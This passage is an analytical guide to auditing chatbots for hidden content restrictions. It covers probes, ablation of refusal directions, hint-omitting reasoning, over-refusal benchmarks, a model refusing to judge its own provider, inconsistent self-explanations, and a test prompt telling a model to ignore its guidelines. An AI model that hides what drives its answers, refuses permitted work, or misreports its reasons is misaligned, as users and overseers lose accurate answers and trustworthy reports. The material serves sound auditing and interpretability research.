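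A model's reasoning often contains things that its answer omits, even on non-political questions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models science and general-knowledge questions with misleading hints, such as a wrong answer that a professor supposedly favoured. In 55.4 percent of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. This rate was 23.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 percent among the other models. Such words appeared in the answer but not in the reasoning in only 0.5 percent of cases.

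These rates aren't directly comparable with those from the DeepSeek audit, because leaving out a hint is different from leaving out the subject of a question. Young also searched for common words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons. But the study shows why a difference between a model's reasoning and its answer isn't enough to establish a political restriction.

A known restriction can produce the same pattern. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a test in which the system prompt contains a password and an instruction to keep it secret. The model sometimes wrote the password in its reasoning while checking the user's guess, but still gave a correct final answer.

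For Corran, the auditor should look in the model's reasoning for facts that the prompt didn't contain. If the user asks about "warehouse staff" and the reasoning mentions the 2023 ruling by name, the model knows about the ruling. The auditor should then compare how often answers about Corran and Arden leave out such facts.

### The model's grade of its own answer

An auditor can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is accurate. If the model writes that Corran won the case and then marks that statement as false, it probably has the information needed to answer correctly. This contradiction is stronger evidence than a missing keyword because it concerns the truth of a particular statement.

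Casademunt and colleagues tried two versions of this test. In one, they presented the answer as if another model had written it. In the other, they asked the model whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased. GPT-4.1-mini graded the same answers for comparison.

| Grading method | Qwen3-32B: false answers flagged | Qwen3-32B: true answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers flagged | Qwen3-VL-8B: true answers flagged |
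|---|---|---|---|---|
| As another model's answer | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| As its own last answer | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| By GPT-4.1-mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |

Qwen3-32B graded the text nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini did when the text was presented as another model's answer. Asking a model to confess was much less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. A chatbot's confession is therefore poor evidence that its previous answer was false.

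The researchers left out answers that were hard to classify as true or false, so these figures describe the clearer cases. The figures also depend on how common false answers are. If only 10 percent of Qwen3-32B's answers were false and its error rates stayed the same, nearly half of the answers it flagged would be true.

The model may also recognise an error without being able to give the right answer, just as people often reject a wrong name but can't recall the correct one. The auditor can ask the model for a correction and check it against the court record, then repeat the test on ordinary mistakes about Arden. If the model recognises its errors equally well for both companies but makes far more of them about Corran, missing knowledge is a less likely explanation.

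### Reading a model's internal activity

An auditor can examine an open-weight model's internal computation before it produces any words. Each layer of the model represents the text as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B. A probe is a simple formula trained to detect a particular piece of information in that list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. To train a probe for politically sensitive questions, the auditor adjusts its weights until it separates examples of sensitive questions from ordinary ones.

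Frank trained such probes on nine open-weight models from five developers, using 24 politically sensitive prompts about China and 24 matched prompts about other subjects. The probes separated the two sets perfectly at every layer he tested. But probes also separated food from technology perfectly, and they did just as well in most layers of Qwen3-8B after he randomly shuffled the "sensitive" and "ordinary" labels. With only 48 prompts and thousands of adjustable weights, training can find a formula that fits almost any labelling.

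For a fairer test, on prompts the probes hadn't seen, Frank trained them on five of the six political subjects and tested them on the sixth, rotating through all six. At the best layer of each of eight models, accuracy ranged from 93.8 to 100 percent. He chose that layer after seeing the results, which inflates the figures for some models. GLM-4's accuracy was 94.8 percent at its best layer but averaged 78.8 percent across the middle and later layers. In a related test, probes trained on shuffled labels were about 50 percent accurate, as expected from guessing.

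The models distinguish these prompts from the controls, but that doesn't mean they know the answers. All of the sensitive prompts concern China and the controls don't, so a probe could succeed by recognising Chinese subjects. A successful probe also doesn't show that a model is restricted. The probe reached 99 percent on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model whose internal activity also separated political prompts from ordinary ones, refused none of the political prompts in English.

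To test knowledge, a probe has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs to do this, then measured knowledge of each question as:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

If a question has two acceptable answers and five wrong ones, there are ten pairs. A score that ranks the acceptable answer higher in eight of them gives K = 0.8. The researchers calculated K with the probe and with measures based on the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it was to generate each answer or to label it true. K was higher with the probe in all three models, by an average of 40 percent, equivalent to 0.70 from the probe and 0.50 from the outputs. The gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

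These were ordinary factual questions, so a gap between internal and expressed knowledge can't by itself be evidence of suppression. The probe also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on about 2,000 separate questions of the same kinds. An auditor should train one probe on neutral facts and compare the resulting gaps for Corran and Arden.

Casademunt and colleagues used a probe trained to distinguish instructions to be accurate from instructions to be inaccurate. They set its threshold to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat. On the smaller Qwen3 model, it flagged 69 percent of false political answers and 3 percent of true ones. On Qwen3-32B, it flagged 86 percent of the false answers but also 43 percent of the true ones. The probe may have been responding partly to the political subject, which the ordinary chat data wouldn't have revealed.

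*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes, and even some methods meant to identify causes, can produce plausible explanations of neural networks whose weights are still random. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Running the whole analysis on an untrained network is therefore a useful control. If a probe finds "hidden knowledge" of the Corran ruling in that network, the method has failed.

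A more encouraging check uses a restriction that researchers impose themselves. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models not to mention certain concepts. The researchers could still detect the concepts in the models' internal activity, and the concepts continued to influence the text even when the models avoided the forbidden words. An instruction can therefore change what a model writes without removing the idea internally. But an instruction that names a concept also puts it into the model's input, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a model has learned a fact that nobody mentions.

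### Removing part of the internal activity

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers use ablation to test whether that information affects the model's answers. They remove part of the internal activity and see whether the answers change.

Frank first averaged the internal activity for the political prompts and for the controls, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a pattern of numbers that tends to be stronger when the subject is political. He then altered the model's activity with this formula:

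h′ = h − α(h · v)v

Here h is the original activity, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and h · v measures how much of the direction is present. The strength, α, controls how much to subtract. For example, if the activity were just two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), setting α to 1 would give (0, 4), which removes the political part and leaves the rest unchanged.

Frank used much higher strengths on Qwen3-8B, from 2 to 20. In the same example, a strength of 8 gives (−21, 4). This pushes the model far in the opposite direction, so a change in its answers might come from the push rather than from the absence of the original signal. The LessWrong post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* notes that a strong enough push can change a model's behaviour even along a direction the model doesn't normally use, and recommends removing the direction as a separate check.

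Frank concludes that ablation removed censorship and restored accurate answers in three of the four models he tested: GLM-4-9B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-mini. People read 32 answers from these models for each condition:

| Type of answer | Before ablation | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
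| Evasive, in line with the Communist Party | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The improvement is small. Removing the political direction produced two more accurate answers and two more partly factual ones. Removing a different direction, associated with refusing harmful requests in general, produced 25 answers that were at least partly factual, compared with 24 for the political direction. There was also little refusal to remove, because before ablation these models refused only 4 to 10 percent of the prompts in a related test. Phi-4-mini comes from Microsoft, so it is an odd choice for demonstrating the removal of Chinese censorship.

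By contrast, after Frank altered Qwen3-8B's political direction, only 1 percent of 96 answers were accurate, while 39 percent described the wrong event and 20 percent gave the wrong date. The model replaced the Tiananmen protests with Pearl Harbor and the Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo. Frank argues that the direction contains factual knowledge as well as whatever triggers censorship. Altering the direction so strongly might also have damaged the model's ability to identify the subject. In either case, the failure doesn't show that Qwen3-8B lacked the facts, and a larger Qwen3 model produced many of them in the elicitation tests.

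Ablation needs its own controls. When Frank removed directions for sentiment, formality and random patterns, the refusal rate changed by at most 8.3 percentage points in any model. This supports a specific effect in Qwen3-8B, because the model refused 23.6 percent of prompts before ablation and removing the control directions changed that rate by no more than 2.8 points. It is much weaker evidence for Phi-4-mini, which refused only 6.3 percent of prompts before ablation and had the 8.3-point change.

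The results also depend on the choice of prompts. Using a direction based only on Tiananmen eliminated nearly all of Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject, but using one based on eight subjects lowered its refusal rate on a broader set of prompts only from 23.6 to about 18 percent. Model size also matters. *How Alignment Routes* reports that the effects of removing individual components were up to 58 times weaker in a model with 72 billion parameters. An ablation that changes nothing in a large model may therefore have missed a restriction spread across many components.

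Ablation does not show whether anyone intended the omission either. A model could have learned to omit the ruling because a manager ordered it, because human raters disliked critical leaflets, or because its developer trained it on answers from another chatbot that also omitted it. In all three cases, the model could pass the same quiz, write the same reasoning, flag the same false answers and have the same internal direction.

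### Testing a closed model

For a closed model, the auditor can repeat questions, give quizzes, use some elicitation methods and ask the model to grade its answers. Access to its reasoning depends on the provider. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) notes that OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model and gave users a summary. If a summary leaves out the tribunal ruling, the auditor can't tell whether the original reasoning did too. Probes and ablations require access to the model's internal activity, which providers of closed models rarely give outsiders.

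An auditor of the Corran chatbot can still rule out ignorance through the ordinary chat window. If the chatbot matches 18 of 20 tribunal rulings to the right company in a quiz, including nine of the ten against Corran, it is probably not guessing. If the leaflets it writes then mention most of the rulings against Arden and none of those against Corran, it is leaving out facts it has learned. The auditor would still need to find out whether the cause is a rule about Corran or a general reluctance to criticise companies that sue.

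## Telling a specific restriction from general caution

A rule about Corran and a general wariness of companies that sue can produce the same refusal rate. A simple model of refusal explains why and shows what else the auditor has to measure.

### A threshold model

Suppose the chatbot gives each request a perceived risk and refuses when that risk exceeds a limit. Requests about one company vary, so assume that their risks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The share refused is then:

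refusal rate = 1 − Φ(limit − mean risk)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a limit of 1.5, the chatbot refuses 6.7 percent of requests about Arden if their mean risk is 0. If requests about Corran have a mean risk of 1 because Corran sues people, the chatbot refuses 30.9 percent of them, which is 24 percentage points higher even though it has no rule about Corran.

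Now suppose that requests about both companies have a mean risk of 0, but the developer has lowered the limit for Corran to 0.5. The chatbot again refuses 30.9 percent of the Corran requests, because the formula uses only the difference between the limit and the mean. Collecting more answers would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

An independent measure of risk can separate the two. Suppose people rate every request, and the chatbot's perception differs from their ratings by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The explanations now predict very different refusal rates for Corran requests with the same rating:

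| Rated risk | General caution (limit 1.5 for every company) | Rule about Corran (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | 97.7% |

Under general caution, Arden requests follow the middle column too, so equally rated requests about the two companies should show no gap.

Poor risk ratings can make general caution look like a specific restriction. Suppose the chatbot perceives risk perfectly and refuses any request with a risk above 1.5, but the auditor relies on a single rater whose errors are as large as the real variation in risk. Among requests rated 0.5, the true risk would average 0.25 for Arden and 0.75 for Corran, because a Corran request with a middling rating is more likely to be a risky one that the rater underrated. The chatbot would refuse about 4 percent of those Arden requests and 14 percent of those Corran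 requests. Averaging the ratings of nine independent raters would shrink the difference in average true risk from 0.5 to 0.1. The raters also need to know about Corran's lawsuits, because the chatbot may be reacting to them. A second language model may be a poor rater because it may have learned the same reluctance.

### Risk levels set from outside

*RefusalBench* tests 19 models on requests for help with protein design, with risk levels taken from official classifications instead of ratings. Each of its 47 tasks comes in three versions: one about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one about a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Subtracting a model's refusal rate on the harmless version from its rate on the most dangerous one shows how strongly its refusals depend on risk.

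Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 78.7 points, although six models refused more often overall. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9 percent of all requests, so its difference could be at most about 15 points. The difference for Claude Opus 4.7 was 65 percent smaller than for earlier versions, but it was no better at detecting dangerous requests, which suggests that it refused more of the harmless ones.

The test also includes 15 openly harmful requests that any cautious model should refuse. DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only one of 75 attempts. If a model rarely refuses these requests but refuses to write leaflets about a particular government, general caution is a poor explanation. However, a developer could have made the model cautious about politics and not about biology.

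The paired versions are matched less closely than the design implies. In one printed example, the harmless version asks for a "tight-binding" protein and the toxin version asks for a "specific" one. The two also name different software. The toxin version labels its target a "select agent", the US government's term for the most tightly controlled germs and toxins, so a model could react to that label without assessing the task.

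### Over-refusal and old test sets

Over-refusal is a model's refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question. Safety training that makes a model reject more harmful requests may also make it reject harmless ones like this.

In the threshold model, stronger safety training lowers the limit for everything. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1 raises refusals from 6.7 to 15.9 percent for Arden and from 30.9 to 50 percent for Corran. The gap widens from 24 to 34 percentage points even though the training did not target Corran. An auditor who sees a gap grow after an update should therefore convert the rates to positions on the normal curve before comparing them. On that scale, the two companies are one standard deviation apart both before and after the update.

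Two older test sets showed that over-refusal was common. XSTest used 250 handwritten safe requests, and OR-Bench used 80,000. OR-Bench found that, across 32 models, the safer ones tended to refuse harmless requests more often. Neither set is much use today as a baseline for caution. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six recent models on a large pool of requests and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated", with almost no over-refusal left to detect. An auditor who measured caution with XSTest might conclude that a current chatbot has none, then blame a hidden rule for every refusal about Corran. The baseline has to come from requests as sensitive as the ones suspected of being restricted.

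### Controls that hold sensitivity constant

If the auditor suspects that the chatbot's maker is protecting Corran because Corran is a large customer, the most useful comparison is with other chains that sue their critics but buy nothing from the maker. If the chatbot refuses 31 percent of leaflets about Corran, 29 percent about these chains and 7 percent about Arden, caution about litigious companies explains nearly all of the gap between Corran and Arden. If it refuses only 12 percent of leaflets about the other litigious chains, that caution leaves 19 points of the gap unexplained.

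Frequent refusals of plainly harmless questions about Corran would be strong evidence of a block on the company's name, but an absence of refusals doesn't rule out a rule against criticism. If these questions have a mean risk of −2, the chatbot would refuse 0.02 percent of them at the normal limit and 0.6 percent at the lowered one, so an audit of ordinary size would find no refusals at either limit. Pan and Xu's less-sensitive questions have the same limitation, because a cautious model and a censored one would both answer most of them.

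AI companies have built tests for political bias that compare a model's answers on opposite sides of the same dispute. Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, each asking for the same task from a left-leaning and a right-leaning perspective, and compares the quality of the two answers as well as refusals. General caution about a subject such as abortion should affect both answers about equally, so comparing them removes much of its effect. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (2025) also varies how emotionally charged the question is, which helps show whether a model's answers change because of the political side or the emotional wording.

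Comparing pairs of opposing positions can mislead in two ways. First, the sides may differ in real risk, which could explain a gap. For example, one position may more often be expressed through insults to a minority. Second, a rule that restricts both sides equally produces no gap. If a company banned its chatbot from discussing abortion, every pair on that subject would look balanced, and only a comparison with other disputes, such as gun control, would reveal the ban.

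### Learned incapacity

A model's own developer is an obvious topic to test in this kind of audit, since the company has both a motive and the means to restrict criticism of itself. In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) infers such a restriction from one 86-turn conversation, in Korean, with a commercial model that the paper calls Model-Z. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training that rewards answers human raters prefer.)

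Lee sorted every reply into three categories: normal performance, functional refusal (the model claims to be unable to do a task that it could logically do) and meta-narrative (the model describes its own role or rules). Most replies in roughly the first 30 turns were normal performance. Refusals and meta-narratives became more common as the questions moved to the provider and its policies.

Model-Z analysed the Korean market for AI hiring software in detail, which Lee takes as evidence that it could judge companies. It then declined to judge its own provider, citing a lack of internal documents, although it had needed none for other firms. Lee concludes that training had taught it to withhold an ability it had, and calls this "learned incapacity" by analogy with learned helplessness, in which animals and people who can't escape something unpleasant may stop trying even when escape becomes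 possible. When Lee pointed out the double standard, Model-Z agreed that it was "an obvious inconsistency from an external point of view".

The comparison with other companies controls for the model and the user, but not for the task. Forecasting a start-up's prospects requires public information about a market. Answering several of the provider questions required inside knowledge of whether the company had deliberately trained the model to push users towards a more expensive product. A model with no special bias towards its provider might well make the forecast and decline to answer those questions.

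Lee's coding of the turns also makes it harder to tell a specific restriction from general caution. Lee counts turn 61 as a functional refusal, but in that turn Model-Z told the user that they had not really discovered how to manipulate a language model's internals, which was probably correct. Lee also counts turns 40 and 41 as refusals, although Model-Z conceded there that its recommendations sounded like a sales pitch.

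Lee chose the material partly because the model had refused a kind of analysis for sensitive subjects while performing it for others, so that difference can't also count as a finding about how the model usually behaves. The sensitive questions also came mostly later in the conversation, after the user had repeatedly pointed out contradictions and pressed the model to justify them. Subject, position in the conversation and pressure therefore all changed together, and the model's earlier refusals were still in its context when it wrote later ones.

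Lee considers three rival explanations. A keyword filter seems unlikely because paraphrased questions also drew refusals. Missing information seems insufficient because the model analyzed other firms. Caution about legal liability partly fits the data, and Lee acknowledges that it is compatible with learned incapacity. An auditor would need to rule out this general caution.

The paper's mathematics has the same gap. Lee defines G = A − C, where A is the pressure from safety rules and C is the model's competence, and makes the underlying tendency to refuse an S-shaped function of G. As in the threshold model, only the difference matters, so with a sensitivity of 1, A = 3 and C = 2 give the same 73 percent tendency to refuse as A = 1.5 and C = 0.5. Lee never measures A or C separately, and estimates G for each of the 86 turns from the labels that G is supposed to explain. One setting controls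 how smoothly G may change from turn to turn. Lee chose it so that the predicted probability of a meta-narrative averaged about 0.5 in the turns with that label, then interpreted the resulting values near 0.5 as a sign that the model was in a transitional state, even though the choice of setting largely guaranteed them.

Lee presents the study as a demonstration of method and makes no claim about how common the pattern is or what causes it. It does show what a follow-up should test. An auditor could ask models from several developers for the same criticism of each developer, using only public information, with every request in a fresh conversation and in random order. The results might look like this invented example:

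| Model's developer | Refuses criticism of A | Refuses criticism of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15% |
| B | 25% | 20% |
| C | 25% | 15% |

A's model refuses criticism of A 25 points more often than criticism of B. But the model from C, which has no stake in either company, has a 10-point gap in the same direction, perhaps because A is involved in more lawsuits. The other 15 points may come from A's model protecting A. B's model has a 5-point gap, smaller than C's, so it may protect B slightly. Without C, the auditor would see only the 20-point difference between the first two rows and couldn't tell how much of it came from each model.

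A model with no rule about A could still show such a gap. Lee suggests that a model may refuse when it can't tell whether a question is about itself. In informal trials with other systems, refusals fell noticeably once the user made clear that "Model-Z is not you". If that holds up, a model might handle questions about its developer badly because it confuses them with questions about itself. The auditor could test this by asking about the developer's office leases or share price.

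### Denials of consciousness

Many chatbots say they have no feelings or consciousness when users ask. Developers have trained at least some of them to say this, and researchers disagree about whether the training suppresses something, which is a separate question from whether any model is conscious. The dispute is useful to an auditor because the researchers have tried to distinguish a restriction on one kind of statement from the general effects of safety training.

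Denials of preferences and experience are far from universal. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, held 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment", wrote the piece, and then described what writing it had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4 percent of the conversations and denied experience in 18 percent of the later surveys. Kimi K2.5 denied preferences 2.5 percent of the time and experience 100 percent of the time, while GPT-5.1's rates were 5 and 85 percent. Qwen 3.5 models denied both 82 to 95 percent of the time.

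DeTure argues that such training teaches models to misrepresent themselves, because a model that denies having preferences still chooses one writing prompt over another. But a consistent choice shows a preference only in a minimal sense, and a model that denies having preferences may mean that it feels no enjoyment. The experiment also doesn't compare these denials with how models respond when a user invites other false or doubtful claims, such as having had a childhood.

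In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models reported an experience in 66 to 100 percent of trials. In three control conditions, the models first wrote about Roman history, first generated ideas about consciousness, or were asked the question without a task beforehand. Six of the seven models almost never reported an experience in any of the control conditions.

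Claude 4 Opus was the exception, with reports in 100 percent of the trials that asked the question without any lead-in. The paper's sample answers for that condition are hard to reconcile with this figure. One begins with the statement that the model "cannot identify a clear subjective experience", which would count as no report under the judge's instructions.

Berg and colleagues then looked inside another model, Llama 3.3 70B, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns called features, which people can label. They selected features associated with deception and roleplay. After the focusing exercise, the model said it was conscious in 96 percent of trials when they suppressed these features and 16 percent when they amplified them. Suppressing the features also improved its answers to a set of questions about common misconceptions. They write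 that, taken at face value, this implies that models may be "roleplaying their denials".

An obvious objection is that suppressing the features might simply weaken safety training in general. To check, they made the same changes while requesting content that safety training discourages, and had a judge score how objectionable each answer was from 1 (not at all) to 5:

| Control topic | Features amplified | Features suppressed | Difference |
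|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Political | 1.90 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Self-harm | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Sexual | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Violent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Suppression didn't release objectionable content. Where the scores changed, they were higher with the features amplified, the opposite of what the objection predicts. However, nearly every score is at the bottom of the scale, and a general weakening of caution could greatly change the answers about consciousness while leaving the control topics almost untouched. In the threshold model, if suppression raised the limit for everything from 1.5 to 3, refusals would fall from 77 to 23 percent for a question with a mean risk of 2.25, but only from nearly 100 to 98 percent for violent requests with a mean risk of 5. Requests that the model normally refuses about half the time would have been a much better test.

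Another of their results complicates the idea that suppression uncovers an honest answer. When they suppressed the same features without the focusing exercise, the model never reported an experience in any of the three control conditions. Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect depends on self-reference. It also means that suppressing the "deception" features did not remove the trained denial in ordinary conversation.

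Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, replies to such arguments by tracing where the wording of the denials comes from. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining dataset of 383 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later dataset, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example conversations used to post-train OLMo 2, a small open model.

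Šekrst then tested OLMo 2 at each stage of training. On questions about the model's inner life, 30 percent of the base model's continuations contained claims of experience and 41 percent contained denials. For the finished assistant, the figures were 8 percent and 59 percent. When Šekrst removed the hidden markers that label the assistant's turn, claims rose to 32 percent, so the trained denial depends heavily on the chat format.

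Small changes to the question also changed the answers. The finished assistant said no in 23 of 25 tries when asked "Are you conscious?" It said yes nine times when asked for one word without hedging, and 19 times when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Šekrst argues that those 19 answers, which someone looking for suppression might take for the truth, are no better as evidence than the denials, since both follow the prompt and neither has a known connection to any inner state. When asked for a diary entry as itself, the same assistant described a human day in 24 of 25 tries, with jogging and birdsong.

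This tracing is good evidence that post-training created the habit of denial, but it is not evidence that the denial hides a true answer. No knowledge test is available here, because nobody has the equivalent of a court record to check the answer against. The models also had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger assistants may behave differently.

**A wider effect than self-description.** Safety training may affect much more than what models say about themselves. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, removed the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests from three small open-weight models. The models' average rating of their own minds rose from 2.17 to 4.77 on a ten-point scale. Their ratings of other things rose as well:

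| Rated subject | Before removal | After removal | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |

Ratings of human minds barely changed, and belief in God rose slightly. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) had reported a similar pattern for animals and spirits. An auditor who asked only about the models' own minds would have mistaken an effect on nearly everything that isn't human for a narrow restriction on self-description.

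Kim and colleagues added a placebo by keeping the same subjects but asking about physical properties such as durability. In one of the models, they compared internal directions before and after post-training. The direction for attributing minds had become more opposed to the safety direction, while the direction for physical properties showed no significant change. This makes it unlikely that the subjects caused the shift. However, they used the placebo to test the model's internal geometry, not its ratings. Collecting durability ratings from the models with the refusal direction removed would show whether the removal raises their ratings of everything non-human.

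The title says the change "restores" human beliefs, which fits the ratings for animals. In the other rows, the original ratings already matched the human averages and the altered ratings exceeded them, so the higher ratings aren't necessarily what the models would have given if safety training hadn't interfered.

Kim and colleagues changed these answers by removing a direction for refusing harmful requests in general, which suggests that ordinary caution contributes to the denials. Berg and colleagues argue for a more specific restriction. Both could be right, since Berg and colleagues altered different features in a different model. But their control topics scored near the minimum, so general caution could still explain their results.

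### Comparing answers with published rules

A restriction that the developer has published isn't hidden, even if it seems odd in a chat. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution publicly describe how each company wants its models to behave. An auditor can look up the suspected topic in these documents, write down what answers to expect, and compare them with the model's actual answers.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not make confident claims that they are or aren't conscious, and Anthropic's constitution, as Šekrst describes it, calls for Claude to remain uncertain. Yet in the control conditions of Berg and colleagues, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet flatly denied having any experience. The published rules can't explain those denials, but that doesn't prove a secret rule caused them. Anthropic published its constitution in 2026, after these tests,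 and a company's older training data can keep producing a stock phrase after its policy has changed. The auditor should use the rules in force when the developer trained the model, then repeat the test on a newer model to see whether its answers have moved towards the current rules.

Hedging may also come from training. OLMo 2, whose developers did not instruct it to be uncertain, hedged in only 12 of 1,250 answers. If a deployed assistant regularly says it doesn't know whether it is conscious, its developer probably trained it to.

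An auditor can also test a suspicion against a developer's published rules. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be as candid about Anthropic as about anyone else, and should help with a critical news story about the company if it would help with similar stories about others. If Claude refused to help with such stories about Anthropic more often than rival developers' models did, after allowing for how it treats other companies, its behaviour would contradict the published rule. The auditor could then call the restriction undisclosed, but couldn't conclude from the contradiction that anyone at Anthropic intended the restriction.

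### Whether models can explain their refusals

A chatbot's explanation of why it refused is weak evidence of the cause. The Oversight Board's study showed models citing policies that they applied unevenly, and Lee's conversation shows how readily a model's explanation follows the user's. In turn 43, Model-Z's answer was that nothing forbade it to judge its provider and that it had no basis for a judgment. In turn 51, after Lee asked it to discuss itself as a fictional system, its answer was that a "tailored safety rule" suppressed criticism of the company. These explanations contradict each other, and the model received no new information about its training between them. By turn 80, it was describing the fictional system as a tool for "gaslighting all of humanity", an answer that would look like a confession if posted alone.

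Šekrst counts a report as evidence of a state only if that state helped to produce the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The auditor should therefore ask whether the chatbot would have given the same explanation for Corran if no rule existed. If it also blames "company policy" for refusing a leaflet about an invented supermarket, its explanation is very weak evidence of a rule about Corran. The same problem makes stock phrases weak evidence. In *RefusalBench*, 99.8 percent of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, safety policy, whether the task involved a human protein or a toxin.

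Written reasoning is often more revealing than the final answer, as Young's study of misleading hints showed, but it can also omit causes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied cases where adding a hint to a question switched a model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent. Even if a model's reasoning about a Corran leaflet never mentions a rule, a rule could still be affecting its answer.

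A model's explanation can still give the auditor a hypothesis to test. Berg and colleagues cite experiments in which Betley and colleagues trained models to follow a policy that was never described to them, and the models could later describe it. If the chatbot says that it avoids criticising companies involved in litigation, it should also refuse leaflets about other companies in court, and it should write the Corran leaflet once the user mentions that Corran has settled its last case. If it writes all the other leaflets and still refuses the one about Corran, the explanation is wrong.

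## Finding where in the service the restriction sits

Suppose the chatbot writes leaflets about every other litigious chain but refuses to write one about Corran. The cause could be in the model's weights, the system prompt, a filter or a router. Locating it helps the auditor work out who the restriction affects and can also provide evidence of intent. Somebody must have written a system prompt that names Corran, whereas a tendency in the weights may be an accident of training.

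### Sending the same requests by several routes

Programmers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the provider's computers. If the model is open-weight, other companies can host it and the auditor can run a downloaded copy. Each route involves different parts of the service:

| Route | What can affect the answer |
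|---|---|
| The provider's app | The weights, the app's system prompt, filters, routing, web search, and memory of earlier chats |
| The provider's API | The weights, some of the provider's filters and routing, and usually a system prompt that the auditor writes |
| Another company's host | The weights, plus that company's own filters and settings |
| A downloaded copy | The weights, plus whatever the auditor adds |

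The auditor sends the same prompts by every route, in random order over the same few days, and includes control topics each time. The refusal rates might look like this invented example:

| Route | Corran | Other litigious chains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 61% | 15% | 46 points |
| API | 36% | 14% | 22 points |
| Another host | 35% | 13% | 22 points |
| Downloaded copy | 35% | 13% | 22 points |

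The downloaded copy has no filter or system prompt, so its 22-point gap comes from the weights alone. The gap is 24 points wider in the app. The API's results are close to the downloaded copy's, so the extra refusals probably come from something that only the app uses. If the API had matched the app, a filter or router on the provider's servers would be a more likely cause. A gap that appeared only on the other company's host would suggest that company's own settings were the cause.

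Subtracting one route's refusal rate from another's can understate how much a filter blocks. If a filter blocks 40 percent of the Corran requests at random and the model refuses 35 percent of the rest, users see refusals 61 percent of the time (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.35). Subtracting the model's 35 percent leaves 26 points, although the filter blocks 40 percent of requests. If the filter blocked only requests that the model would have refused anyway, the difference would be zero.

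An auditor can reach a closed model only through the app, the API and perhaps a cloud company that resells access. If refusals are equally common through all of these routes, the cause could be the weights or a filter that every route shares. Within a single route, text that appears on the screen and then vanishes suggests an output filter, because the model had already begun its answer. An error code may identify the filter. A refusal that arrives in a fifth of a second, when answers normally take two seconds to begin, probably didn't come from the main model. A label or log may show which model answered. The bill may also help, since Anthropic charges for a substitute model's answer at that model's own rate, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

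### Differences between routes that can mislead

The app and the API may run different versions of a model under the same name. Another host may serve a retrained copy, or one compressed to save money. Temperature and system prompts can also differ, and SpeechMap's measurements of Grok showed how far a new system prompt can shift refusals. Even a downloaded copy can mislead an auditor who leaves out the hidden markers that label each speaker's turn. Šekrst found that removing them made a small model's trained denials much less common.

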